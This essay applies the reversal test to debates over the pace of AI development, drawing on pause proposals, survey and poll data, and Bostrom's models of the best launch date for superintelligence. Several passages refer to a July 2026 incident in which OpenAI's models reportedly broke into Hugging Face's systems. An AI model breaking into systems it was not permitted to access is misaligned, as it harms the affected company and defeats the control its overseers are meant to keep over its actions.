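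This answer depends on the downsides of intervening, so one way to check it is to imagine the pace of AI progress changing without anyone intervening. Would opponents of slowing AI be sorry if progress slowed by 5% because a research problem turned out to be harder than expected? Would they also be sorry if it sped up by 5% because a problem turned out to be easier? Someone who answers yes to both thinks the current pace is better than a slightly slower or faster one, and the downsides of intervening can't be their reason for thinking so.

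People who say that slowing AI is bad sometimes mean only that never having advanced AI would be bad. In 2023 Alexander estimated that there was about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, but a more than 50% chance that without AI, humanity would be dead or its societies in severe decline within a century. He added that this did not commit him to supporting acceleration, because short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers.

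A rough calculation supports Alexander. If a 50% risk from other dangers is spread evenly over a hundred years, each year of delay adds about half a percentage point. If the two kinds of disaster are equally bad, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 20% to anything below 19.5%. Alexander expected the other dangers to take generations to become serious, so a year's delay now would add even less risk. A pause might not reduce the risk from AI by that much, but someone can consistently think both that AI must come eventually and that it is coming too fast.

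### Objections based on liberty

Some people oppose a ban on AI development because they think governments have no right to stop peaceful research. The reversal test concerns only consequences, so it does not apply to this objection. The same principle may rule out taxing people to pay for faster AI. A libertarian can therefore oppose government efforts either to slow AI or to speed it up without having a view on how fast it should develop.

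The principle gives no reason to object when a company slows down voluntarily. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its model training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause restricted nobody's liberty, so a critic of bans who also thinks it was a mistake must have some further objection, probably about consequences, and the reversal test applies to that objection.

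Effects on liberty can also count among the consequences of slowing or speeding AI. Mowshowitz quotes Hammond's reply to critics who saw coordinated pacing as a threat to liberalism. Hammond argues that liberalism began when people jointly deferred to a higher power to preserve their agency and avoid killing each other. He adds that uncontrolled AI progress could concentrate power and destabilise society, which would be a disaster for liberals. This second point is a good reply to critics who want as much freedom as possible in the future, and it is fair to ask them whether faster AI would make people freer. But it does not address the objection that a ban would violate people's rights whatever its results.

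### Who has to answer

People who want AI to develop faster pass the test, because they aren't defending the present pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Sam Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration. Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends acceleration against the argument that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than getting the benefits of AI sooner. Barnett replies that this reasoning applies much better to an asteroid, which could permanently end intelligent life on Earth, than to AI. One can disagree with him about the value of a future run by machines and still accept that he passes the test.

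People who want AI development to slow down also pass the reversal test. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the usual case for slowing down, which is that people need enough time at each stage of AI development to do the safety research that would make the next stage safe. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is irrational for anyone to work on AI capabilities at a leading company now, and argues that if one company stopped, the others could stop more easily. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause, reminding them that all three had promised to stop if they could not make their systems safe.

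People can also switch sides without the reversal test applying to them. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt to new capabilities. He may have been wrong before or after the attack, but he wasn't recommending an unchanged pace at either time.

Someone like Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, is harder to classify. He has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". He therefore wants AI to progress faster than it does now, but slower than he otherwise expects. He passes the reversal test however he is classified, because he does not want today's pace.

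Mowshowitz thinks many signatories are in a similar position, and that most of them want AI to develop at least as fast as the letter's opponents want. Suppose today's pace is 1. An opponent expects it to stay there and is happy with that, while a signatory expects it to rise to 10 and would prefer 3. The signatory asks for a slowdown but wants AI to develop three times as fast as it does today, which is faster than the opponent wants. Which of them faces the reversal test depends on the pace each wants.

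The reversal test challenges people who oppose both slowing AI and public measures to speed it up, if their reasons concern the consequences of the pace itself. Alexander describes a "No Pause" position, which he attributes to Belrose, that people should perhaps keep the current rate of progress. He gives three possible reasons for it. Research on alignment (making AI systems do what people want) may be going well. A pause might let China take the lead. And because chips would keep improving during a pause, companies might make a sudden leap when it ended, which would be more dangerous than gradual progress.

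The first two are not reasons to prefer the present pace to a faster one. If alignment research is going well, developers might safely go a little faster, which would also increase America's lead over China. President Trump's worry about China is also a reason to go faster, so he passes the reversal test if he would also welcome a faster American pace.

The fear of a sudden leap is different because it counts against acceleration as well as against a pause. But a steady pace slightly below today's would be even more gradual, if chips also improved more slowly. So if Belrose also opposes acceleration, she needs to explain why the advantages of speed and gradual progress balance at the present pace. Her predictions about illegal laboratories and government approval don't explain this, although they are a serious argument against a ban.

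In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz says that before the Hugging Face attack, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the available tools were poor and it was too early. He did want them to move resources into alignment and safety work, in which he thought they were massively underinvesting. He could object to the means and timing of a slowdown without claiming that the pace of early 2026 was the best one, even though his position looked like one the reversal test would challenge.

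### The same test for supporters of a pause

Supporters of a pause pass the reversal test on the pace of AI development, but the test also applies to the length of the pause. If they want six months and think both five and seven would be worse, they need to explain why six is best. A 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and many participants in the debate that Alexander summarised had signed it. Yet the debate's organisers could find nobody to argue for a simple six-month pause, and Alexander calls the letter a compromise that nobody really supported.

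A round number may still be useful because people can agree on it. In a tentative comment on the EA Forum, the researcher Tom Davidson said he would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, but he accepted that arguing over the exact date might be harmful if it made any pause less likely. Much like a transition cost, this is a reason to keep an agreed figure, and it would apply equally if everyone had agreed on eight months.

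Alexander describes a better answer, which he calls a "surgical pause". Researchers learn more about alignment when they have more advanced models to study, so the pause should begin just before AI becomes dangerous. It should end just before a rival catches up. If China is two years behind, the pause should last just under two years. This gives a specific reason to think one length is best, since a shorter pause would give researchers less time and a longer one would lose the lead.

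The best length for a pause is harder to work out if nobody knows how long the lead is. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be anything from 12 to 36 months, and each month of pause is worth 1 unit of safety. Each month of pause after the twelfth then adds a 1 in 24 chance of losing the lead. The pause should last 12 months if losing the lead would do more than 24 units of harm, and the full 36 months if it would do less. Supporters of a surgical pause therefore need to estimate both how long the lead is and how bad it would be to lose it.

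Other supporters let the length depend on how soon a condition is met, rather than fixing it in advance. Manheim's proposal, as Alexander presents it, would have the pause last until governments had set up an agency to regulate AI. Lifland wants to prevent the most dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. One can still ask why the condition should not be a little stricter or looser, especially when it is as imprecise as "high confidence".

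One can also ask why Amodei's proposed waiting period should be 60 to 90 days rather than longer or shorter. He treats that length as a starting point and would let a government agency increase it substantially. Lifland would make it longer from the start. Neither claims that 60 to 90 days is best, so neither has to show that it is.

Anyone who wants to pause AI at its present level also needs a reason not to reverse some of the progress already made. Manheim reported that a significant group of people wanted, for safety reasons, to return to the AI that existed before GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Two reasonable arguments against going back are that people already depend on existing systems and that there is no way to recall models that anyone can download.

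### How fast people want AI to develop

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 2,778 responses, 15% of the people the group reached, although most questions went to only some of them. One question asked which speed of worldwide AI progress over the following five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". It told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Their answers were:

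| Preferred speed | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7% wanted slower progress and 38.4% wanted faster progress. The reversal test challenges only the 26.9% who chose the current speed, and the question's wording rules out some of their usual defences. They could not say that a slowdown would help China, since it would affect everyone equally. Objections based on rights did not apply because the question was about humanity's future, and respondents were not asked whether governments should do anything.

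In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) note that speeds far from the current one were less popular. Almost 80% of respondents chose the current speed or one of the options next to it. Status quo bias might explain this, but so might a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. A fairer check would describe several rates of progress without saying which was the current one. Small changes in wording also had large effects on the answers to some of the survey's other questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The answers are about the AI of 2023, which was advancing more slowly and could do far less than the AI of 2026.

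The public is much more likely than those researchers to want a slower pace. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77% of the 2,123 American adults in a May 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", including 91% of baby boomers and 63% of millennials. The other 23% favoured rapid advances, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The poll did not offer the current speed as an answer, so it can't show how many people prefer that speed and therefore face the reversal test. It also paired slowness with getting things right, which probably made slowness more attractive.

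Several polls in 2026 offered a middle answer. The table compares Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Date in 2026 | People asked | Subject of the question | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
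|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | US registered voters | Use of AI | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | Advance of AI | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | Development of AI technology in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The AP-NORC figures have a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. YouGov (2026) found similar opinions in a poll for *The Economist* that ended on 1 June, in which 22% said AI was advancing at about the right pace and 1% said too slowly. When YouGov asked a similar question on 9–11 May, 71% said too fast and 2% said too slow.

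The people who face the test, those who prefer AI's current pace, are between about a fifth and a third of Americans, but they are most of those who don't want AI to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, 35% of adults thought AI was developing at the right pace or too slowly, and about three quarters of them said the pace was right. In YouGov's June poll, the equivalent share was more than nine in ten. By contrast, most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 who did not want slower progress wanted it faster, and only 41% preferred the current speed.

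Status quo bias may be part of the reason, but "about right" is also an easy answer for someone who has no firm opinion. Pew Research Center let people say they were not sure, which 16% did, and it found the smallest share who thought the pace was right. Even people with a firm opinion might mean only that the pace is tolerable, and have no objection to a slightly different one. The 2023 question is better evidence on this point because it asked which speed would be best.

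Party loyalty may influence the answers too. In YouGov's June poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Trump had spoken out against slowing AI by then, and some Republicans may have followed him. However, the two pollsters also worded their questions differently.

Support for innovation also doesn't show that someone wants a faster pace. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation in its approach to AI. Since only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, at least two in five adults thought it important for the government to promote innovation but didn't think AI was developing too slowly.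 They may want better AI, or more uses for the AI that already exists.

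## What models of timing say about the default launch date

If nobody deliberately changes the course of AI development, companies will at some point launch a system far more capable than people. Slowing or speeding up development would change the launch date. Someone who thinks the default course is best should therefore think that the default launch date is better than the dates shortly before and after it.

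In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated the best launch date under a wide range of assumptions, counting only the interests of people who already exist (the person-affecting view). He discusses both AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) and superintelligence, which goes well beyond that. He does not define either term precisely, because he thinks the argument does not depend on exact definitions.

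### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. The patient has a small risk of dying each day without the operation, and the risk adds up. The operation might kill them, but if they survive they gain many healthy years. They might also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

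His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would reverse ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching now gives people more expected years of life than never launching if

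(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That figure depends on success giving people very long lives and on counting distant years as much as near ones. If success would give people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33%. If people discount future years at 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit falls to about 44%.

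The model also gives no information about the default date, because it compares launching now only with never launching, which hardly anyone recommends. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban, seem to want superintelligence eventually.

### A worked example

Deciding how long to wait is harder. Safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time, but people die in the meantime. The illustration below simplifies Bostrom's model by ignoring the years people live before the launch.

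Let *m* be the yearly death rate, *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *k* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. After *T* years, the launch risk is

*p*(*T*) = *p*₀ × e^(−*kT*)

The chance that someone alive today lives until the launch and then survives it is

e^(−*mT*) × (1 − *p*(*T*))

A little more waiting lowers this chance in proportion to *m* × (1 − *p*), because some people die who would have survived the launch. It raises the chance in proportion to *k* × *p*, because the launch becomes safer. The best date comes when the two are equal:

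*m* × (1 − *p*) = *k* × *p*, so *p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*)

If the death rate *m* is 2.5% a year, which matches 40 remaining years of life, and launch risk falls at a rate *k* of 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 20%. If a launch today would carry a 40% risk, the best delay is about 6.9 years, by which time the risk has halved. This delay raises a person's chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits from 60% to 67%. Waiting 20 years would reduce that chance to 57%, which is lower than if the launch happened today. If a launch today would carry only a 10% risk, any delay would lower the person's chance.

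Suppose the default date is five years away. It is the best date only if the launch risk on that day is 20%. If the risk will be 22%, the best date is about a year later, and if it will be 18%, about a year earlier. Nobody chose the default date to match this threshold, so a match would be luck unless developers waited for the risk to fall to 20%, and companies in a race have strong reasons not to wait.

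Missing the best launch date by a little barely changes each person's chance of survival. In the 22% case, launching on the default date instead of a year later lowers that chance by only about 0.1 percentage points, although across 8 billion people that is some nine million expected deaths. Someone could therefore defend the default date as close to the best, but they would need to estimate the risk on that date and how quickly safety research is reducing it.

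### How long Bostrom's model says to wait

Bostrom's own model includes the years before the launch, which changes the threshold only slightly, to 18.6% with safety progress of 10% a year. The table gives some of his results for the best delay.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | None |
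| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model pointed out the error in the comments on the paper, and the correction matches Bostrom's formula.

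Waits are longest when risk is high and safety progress is slow but real. Very fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough, and waiting achieves nothing if there is no progress. The 1,400 years matter much less here than in the simplest model. At 10% safety progress, a lifespan of a million years would raise the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%, although one reader objected that it would have made immediate launch best in nearly every case. The change is small because a longer life after the launch means that people lose more by dying in a failed launch as well as by dying while waiting.

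The many table entries that show no delay as optimal do not support the default course, because the model assumes that developers could launch today and covers only dates from today onward. In the worked example with a 10% risk, the best date was 6.9 years ago, so today is only the best date still available. Anyone who accepts that calculation should wish that AI had developed faster.

Other assumptions about what people value can greatly change the best delay. With a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, it is 9.4 years in the basic model and 11.3 years with a 3% discount rate. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years, because waiting then postpones better years as well as longer life. Adding some risk aversion raises it to 8.4 years. With only 1% yearly progress, the basic model gives no delay, adding the discount rate gives 29.1 years, adding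 the better quality of life gives no delay again, and adding risk aversion gives 4.4 years.

Bostrom may also underestimate how much people dislike gambling with their lives. He says few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. But a person with the risk aversion he takes from health economics would accept the flip if it tripled the value of their remaining years. Many real people would surely refuse that too. The more cautious people are, the longer they should want to wait.

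The best date also varies from person to person. With *k* at 10% in the simplified formula, someone who expects to live ten more years should accept a launch risk of up to 50%, while someone who expects 60 more should accept up to about 14%. If a launch today carried a 40% risk, the older person would want it immediately and the younger one would want to wait about ten years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to badly off people, many of whom are old or ill, favours an earlier launch. Whatever weights a government chose, the default date would suit only the people whose threshold it matched.

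### Speeding up first and pausing later

Developers can't yet launch AGI, so in a more realistic version Bostrom divides the time before a launch into two phases. In the first, nobody has AGI and safety research reduces the risk by 5% or 10% a year. In the second, AGI exists but its developers hold it back. Because researchers can now study the real system, the risk at first falls much faster, at 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year. After that, the decline slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years and then to 2%.

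Bostrom first treats AGI's arrival date as fixed and asks how long developers should then pause. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year until then. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to get the rapid safety gains. If that risk is 20%, the best pause is less than four months.

He then lets the decision-maker shorten the first phase as well. This version is the most relevant to the reversal test because it allows both an earlier and a later launch. He considers 42 combinations of default date (5, 10 or 20 years), rate of safety progress (two values) and initial risk (seven levels). In 34 of them the best launch date is earlier than the default, in seven it is later, and in one it is the same.

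Bostrom reports these dates relative to the default. Counting from today instead makes the pattern much simpler:

| Risk of a launch today | Best launch date if risk first falls 5% a year | Best launch date if risk first falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Today | Today |
| 5% | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 80% | 7.2 years | 8.0 years |
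| 95% | 10.0 years | 9.5 years |
| 99% | 10.7 years | 9.9 years |

The best launch dates are the same whether AGI would by default arrive in 5, 10 or 20 years. The default affects only whether people have to speed up or slow down to meet them. The only match is between the ten-year default and the best date for one level of risk, which is also ten years. Even then, developers do better than the default course if they reach AGI at least 1.3 years early and use the time saved for a pause, when safety research achieves more.

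Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Its supporters want AI to develop faster now and pause later, so the reversal test doesn't apply to their view of the present pace.

The count of 34 out of 42 does not show that acceleration is probably right, because Bostrom chose the combinations to cover a wide range and did not weight them by how likely they are. Six of the 42 assume a 1% risk. He also lets the decision-maker shorten a 20-year wait for AGI to nothing, though he admits that this phase is hard to influence. The strategy also fails if developers hurry to AGI and a rival then prevents them from pausing, because they would have given up years of ordinary safety research for rapid gains they never got.

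In another version of the model, nobody knows how risky the system is, but developers can test it as they work. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Compared with the best fixed date, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. Developers who commit to a date in advance, including the default date, can't adjust it in response to test results.

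### Counting future generations

The answer changes on an impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the future. Taking that view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that every year of delay in settling space wastes an enormous amount of starlight that could have supported worthwhile lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects) by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

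On those figures, a year of delay loses about a billionth of the value at stake. Using that rate of loss instead of the death rate in the worked example lowers the acceptable launch risk from 20% to one in 100 million. If a launch today carried a 40% risk, reducing it to that level would take about 175 years, even if safety research kept up its pace throughout.

This leaves out the other dangers to humanity that Alexander weighed against AI. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that superintelligence could reduce most of them, so delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is relatively high. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the threshold in the example would be about 1% and the wait would be about 37 years.

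Bostrom cites two earlier models that also weigh the benefits of AI against extinction. Binder (2021) derived a general rule that the best launch date comes when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch equals the yearly risk from other dangers. The worked example follows the same rule, with ordinary deaths in place of extinction. Jones (2024) asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer, and the society should tolerate much more risk if the AI also reduces death rates. Neither model's result refers to what would happen by default.

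Giving the impersonal view even some weight can make the best delay much longer. The reader who found the misprint also calculated what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy, an arbitrary share, for the sake of future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for existing people is 8 months, and they can then expect to live 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, which reduces the launch risk from about 19% to about 6%.

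Someone who gives weight to both views would find that they balance exactly at the default date only if the weights were just right. Slightly more concern for future people would favour a later date.

### Objections and replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström has long admired Bostrom's work but found the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only people alive today and mostly ignores what they actually want. He doubts that an ordinary person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks they would be more likely to find the question absurd.

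Bostrom suggests that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because grandparents who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by grandchildren who want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But this counts only concern for living people, and many people also care whether humanity continues after they die. Häggström is right that a model of what people want should include that concern, and including it would favour a later launch.

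He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. When the researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still analyse the options to inform it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a patient risks their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's.

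Another objection draws on Bostrom's footnote that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would consider the second option monstrous, but for anyone who cares about future generations the first is even worse, because the survivors in the second could rebuild.

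Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include risk aversion, and he discusses separately how the benefits would be distributed. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the results are the same. The critic answered that the problem remains in the later models at lower risks. With a 50% risk today and 5% yearly progress, for instance, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%.

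The critic's argument is stronger, because life expectancy alone can't settle whether a gamble with everyone's life is acceptable. This is a reason to demand a lower risk before launching, but it favours the default date only if the risk will be low enough by then.

Running the model again each year would not postpone the launch forever, although the same critic also suspected that it would produce a three-year delay today and another three-year delay next year. The risk will have fallen by next year, so the best delay will be shorter. In the worked example, it is 6.9 years today and 5.9 years a year from now, which gives the same launch date.

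Other readers argued that the paper neglects ways to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does calculate that the best delays would be longer if death rates fell sharply before the launch, but he does not estimate how likely such a fall is. He agreed in the comments that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch best for existing people.

Bostrom warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and trying to change it may do harm, so he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. He fears that politicians and AI companies will take the calculations as permission to hurry. That would be a misreading, because the paper's warning applies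 to acceleration as much as to a pause. A government that tried to bring AGI forward might provoke a rival to race, and then have no time for the pause that much of the strategy's safety depends on.

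## Reasons for keeping the current speed

The timing models give no special reason to think that the default course of AI development is best. Someone could still defend the present pace by arguing that some process has moved it towards the right value, as natural selection did with the human heart. As Bostrom and Ord argued about evolution, this defence works only if the process has had time to find the best value, circumstances have not changed since, and the process selects for what is good for people.

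For AI, the process would presumably be competition between companies, which doesn't meet these conditions well. Trial and error needs many trials, but the world has only one history of AI development, and the circumstances change every few months. Competition also rewards profit, and the most profitable pace may not be the best one for everyone.

### Whether competition finds the right pace

Suppose each company picks the speed that earns it the most, given what its rivals are doing. Going slightly faster would then make almost no difference to its own profit, so the effect on society depends on everyone else:

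*V*′(*s*) = *B* − *H* − *R*

Suppose one extra unit of speed brings the public a benefit *B*, does the public harm *H*, and takes profit *R* from rival companies. The current speed is best only if *B* equals *H* + *R*.

*B* is probably large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations since 1948, while consumers got most of the rest. At that rate, an advance worth $1 billion to the company that makes it is worth about $44 billion to other people. This suggests that companies left to themselves develop most technology too slowly.

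But AI companies also bear very little of the risk they create. In a disaster that kills eight billion people, a company's owners can lose at most their investment and their own lives. If each life is worth only $1 million, extinction would cost $8 quadrillion, so raising the chance of extinction by about one in 180,000 would cancel a benefit of $44 billion. Nobody can estimate that precisely how a slightly faster pace would change the chance of extinction.

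Racing makes *R* larger. When a company speeds up, it gains partly by taking customers from its rivals, who then speed up too. They may all end up going faster than any of them would like.

There is no reason these three quantities should balance. The public's share of the benefits depends on how quickly competitors copy an invention, the risk depends on how well people understand their AI systems, and the pressure to race depends on how close the competitors are. Doubling the risk, for example, would not double the benefits.

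Governments affect the pace too, but often by accident. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. These measures probably all slow AI a little, though people may support or oppose them for unrelated reasons. If the pace was exactly right before a data centre tax, it is slightly too slow afterwards. The selection argument would be much stronger if a competent agency had spent years adjusting the pace in response to evidence. Amodei's law, so far only a proposal, would give an agency some power of this kind.

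### The costs of intervening

A better defence of the present pace is that changing it would do more harm than good. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Badly designed rules might burden companies with paperwork and delay useful applications without reducing the real dangers. AI development might continue in secret or move abroad, as Belrose also predicted. If the rules exempted national security, development might move into the military, where it would be less open and more focused on destructive uses. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Even a failed campaign could do damage, because people who had warned of a disaster would lose credibility if none followed.

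A pause could also lead to a sudden leap in AI because of an "overhang", a build-up of unused computing power. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, then after a five-year pause companies could buy four times as much for the same money.

Whether such costs justify keeping the present pace depends on how large they are in each direction. Let *d* be the cost of lowering the pace by one unit, and *u* the cost of raising it by one unit, leaving aside the effects of the new pace itself. No small change is worth making when

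−*d* < *V*′(*s*) < *u*

This condition covers a whole range of slopes, so the defender no longer has to believe in a remarkable coincidence.

But *u* may be much smaller than *d*, because much of Bostrom's list has no counterpart for acceleration. Speeding AI up wouldn't require inspectors to catch companies breaking the rules in secret, and a subsidy wouldn't drive researchers abroad. A government could speed AI up just by approving power stations more quickly. This might still provoke a rival country, concentrate power in a few companies or anger the public, so *u* is not zero.

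If *u* is close to zero, though, the condition holds only when *V*′(*s*) is roughly zero or negative, so AI is already going at least as fast as it should. Someone who opposes slowing AI because of the side effects, but can't name similar side effects of speeding it up, therefore has two consistent options. They can favour acceleration, or they can say that AI may well be going too fast but slowing it would make matters worse.

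The size of *d* depends on who slows development and how. Bostrom is least worried about a surgical pause by the leading company, which needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he puts the present lead at only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would bring more bureaucracy and a greater danger of military exemptions. He thinks it would be more likely to outlast its purpose if it came from a popular movement against AI than if officials introduced it for practical reasons. An international ban with inspections could prevent military exemptions, but if it lasted too long, development could not continue anywhere. He also mentions a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

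Opponents of slowing AI sometimes describe the worst of these methods and conclude that the pace should stay as it is. To justify that conclusion, they would have to show that even the cheapest method costs more than it is worth. Some costs hardly depend on the size of the slowdown. An inspection system, for example, might be almost as expensive for a 2% slowdown as for a 50% one. If it costs 5 units and the two slowdowns would bring benefits of 1 and 20, only the large one is worthwhile. This kind of cost is a good answer to the reversal test, which is about small changes, but it doesn't rule out a large slowdown.

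Regulation may also go further than anyone intended. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander argues that regulators usually prevent bad things but also prevent good ones. American drug regulators keep most medicines safe, but approval is so expensive that few new ones appear. He overstates this when he says the United States has had no major nuclear accident since 1975, because a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. His general point is still plausible, so a government aiming to slow AI by 10% might slow it by 90%. Alexander thinks people who expect AI to destroy the world should perhaps accept this, while people who expect little worse than more spam should not.

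### Extinction and the indefinite pause

Extinction is irreversible, whereas a government that slows AI by mistake can usually let it speed up again. This is a reason to err on the side of going too slowly, not to keep the current speed, so anyone who opposes acceleration because of it should also see some appeal in a slowdown.

Delay also does some permanent damage. About 62 million people die every year, and a cure that arrives a year late does not bring back anyone who died in the meantime. However, these deaths do not end humanity's future.

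A pause could damage that future if it never ended. In the 2023 debate that Alexander summarised, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause might be hard to control once it had started. He cited supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and regulators so strict that nuclear plant construction almost stopped for decades. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's government ordered the country's oldest reactors shut for three months, but they never reopened, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But biologists who suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 resumed them the next year under safety guidelines.

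Bostrom suggests two ways in which a pause might be extended again and again. The first is that people often give far more weight to the next few minutes than to the distant future. A swimmer who has resolved to swim may balk at the cold water, and a constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50% a minute. A government might similarly resolve to launch advanced AI in five years, then balk when the day came and set a new date. The second is that a pause could continue even if everyone were consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they always have time to wait a few decades, and by the time they are old, others with the same reasons for waiting will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about such delay if one company or an international body controls the timing.

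A rough calculation shows how much the danger of an endless pause might matter. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction if development continues. A two-year pause would cut this to 17%, but there is a 5% chance that the pause would never end. Pausing would then leave about a 16% chance that AI causes extinction (17% of the remaining 95%). If the two-year delay itself does no harm, the pause is worthwhile unless a permanent ban would be more than about 77% as bad as extinction. People who think that nearly everything worth hoping for depends on advanced AI may believe a ban would be that bad, but those who could be content with a long human future without it will not.

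It is also unlikely that a pause would both push much of the work to other countries and last forever. If other countries can easily continue the work, the pause will collapse when they catch up. The pause might last if nobody can continue, but then the work has not moved elsewhere. Barnett himself concluded that a temporary pause probably wouldn't become permanent without a global police state. Alexander thinks it silly to worry about that, because global treaties usually fail when countries don't sign them or they don't work, and voters who dislike AI will not support a ban that interferes with their laptops. He used an online forecasting tool that predicted a technological singularity in 2040, and found that even drastic limits on computing power delayed it only to 2070. He was not completely reassured, since people a century ago would have been surprised to learn that California could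 effectively ban building houses.

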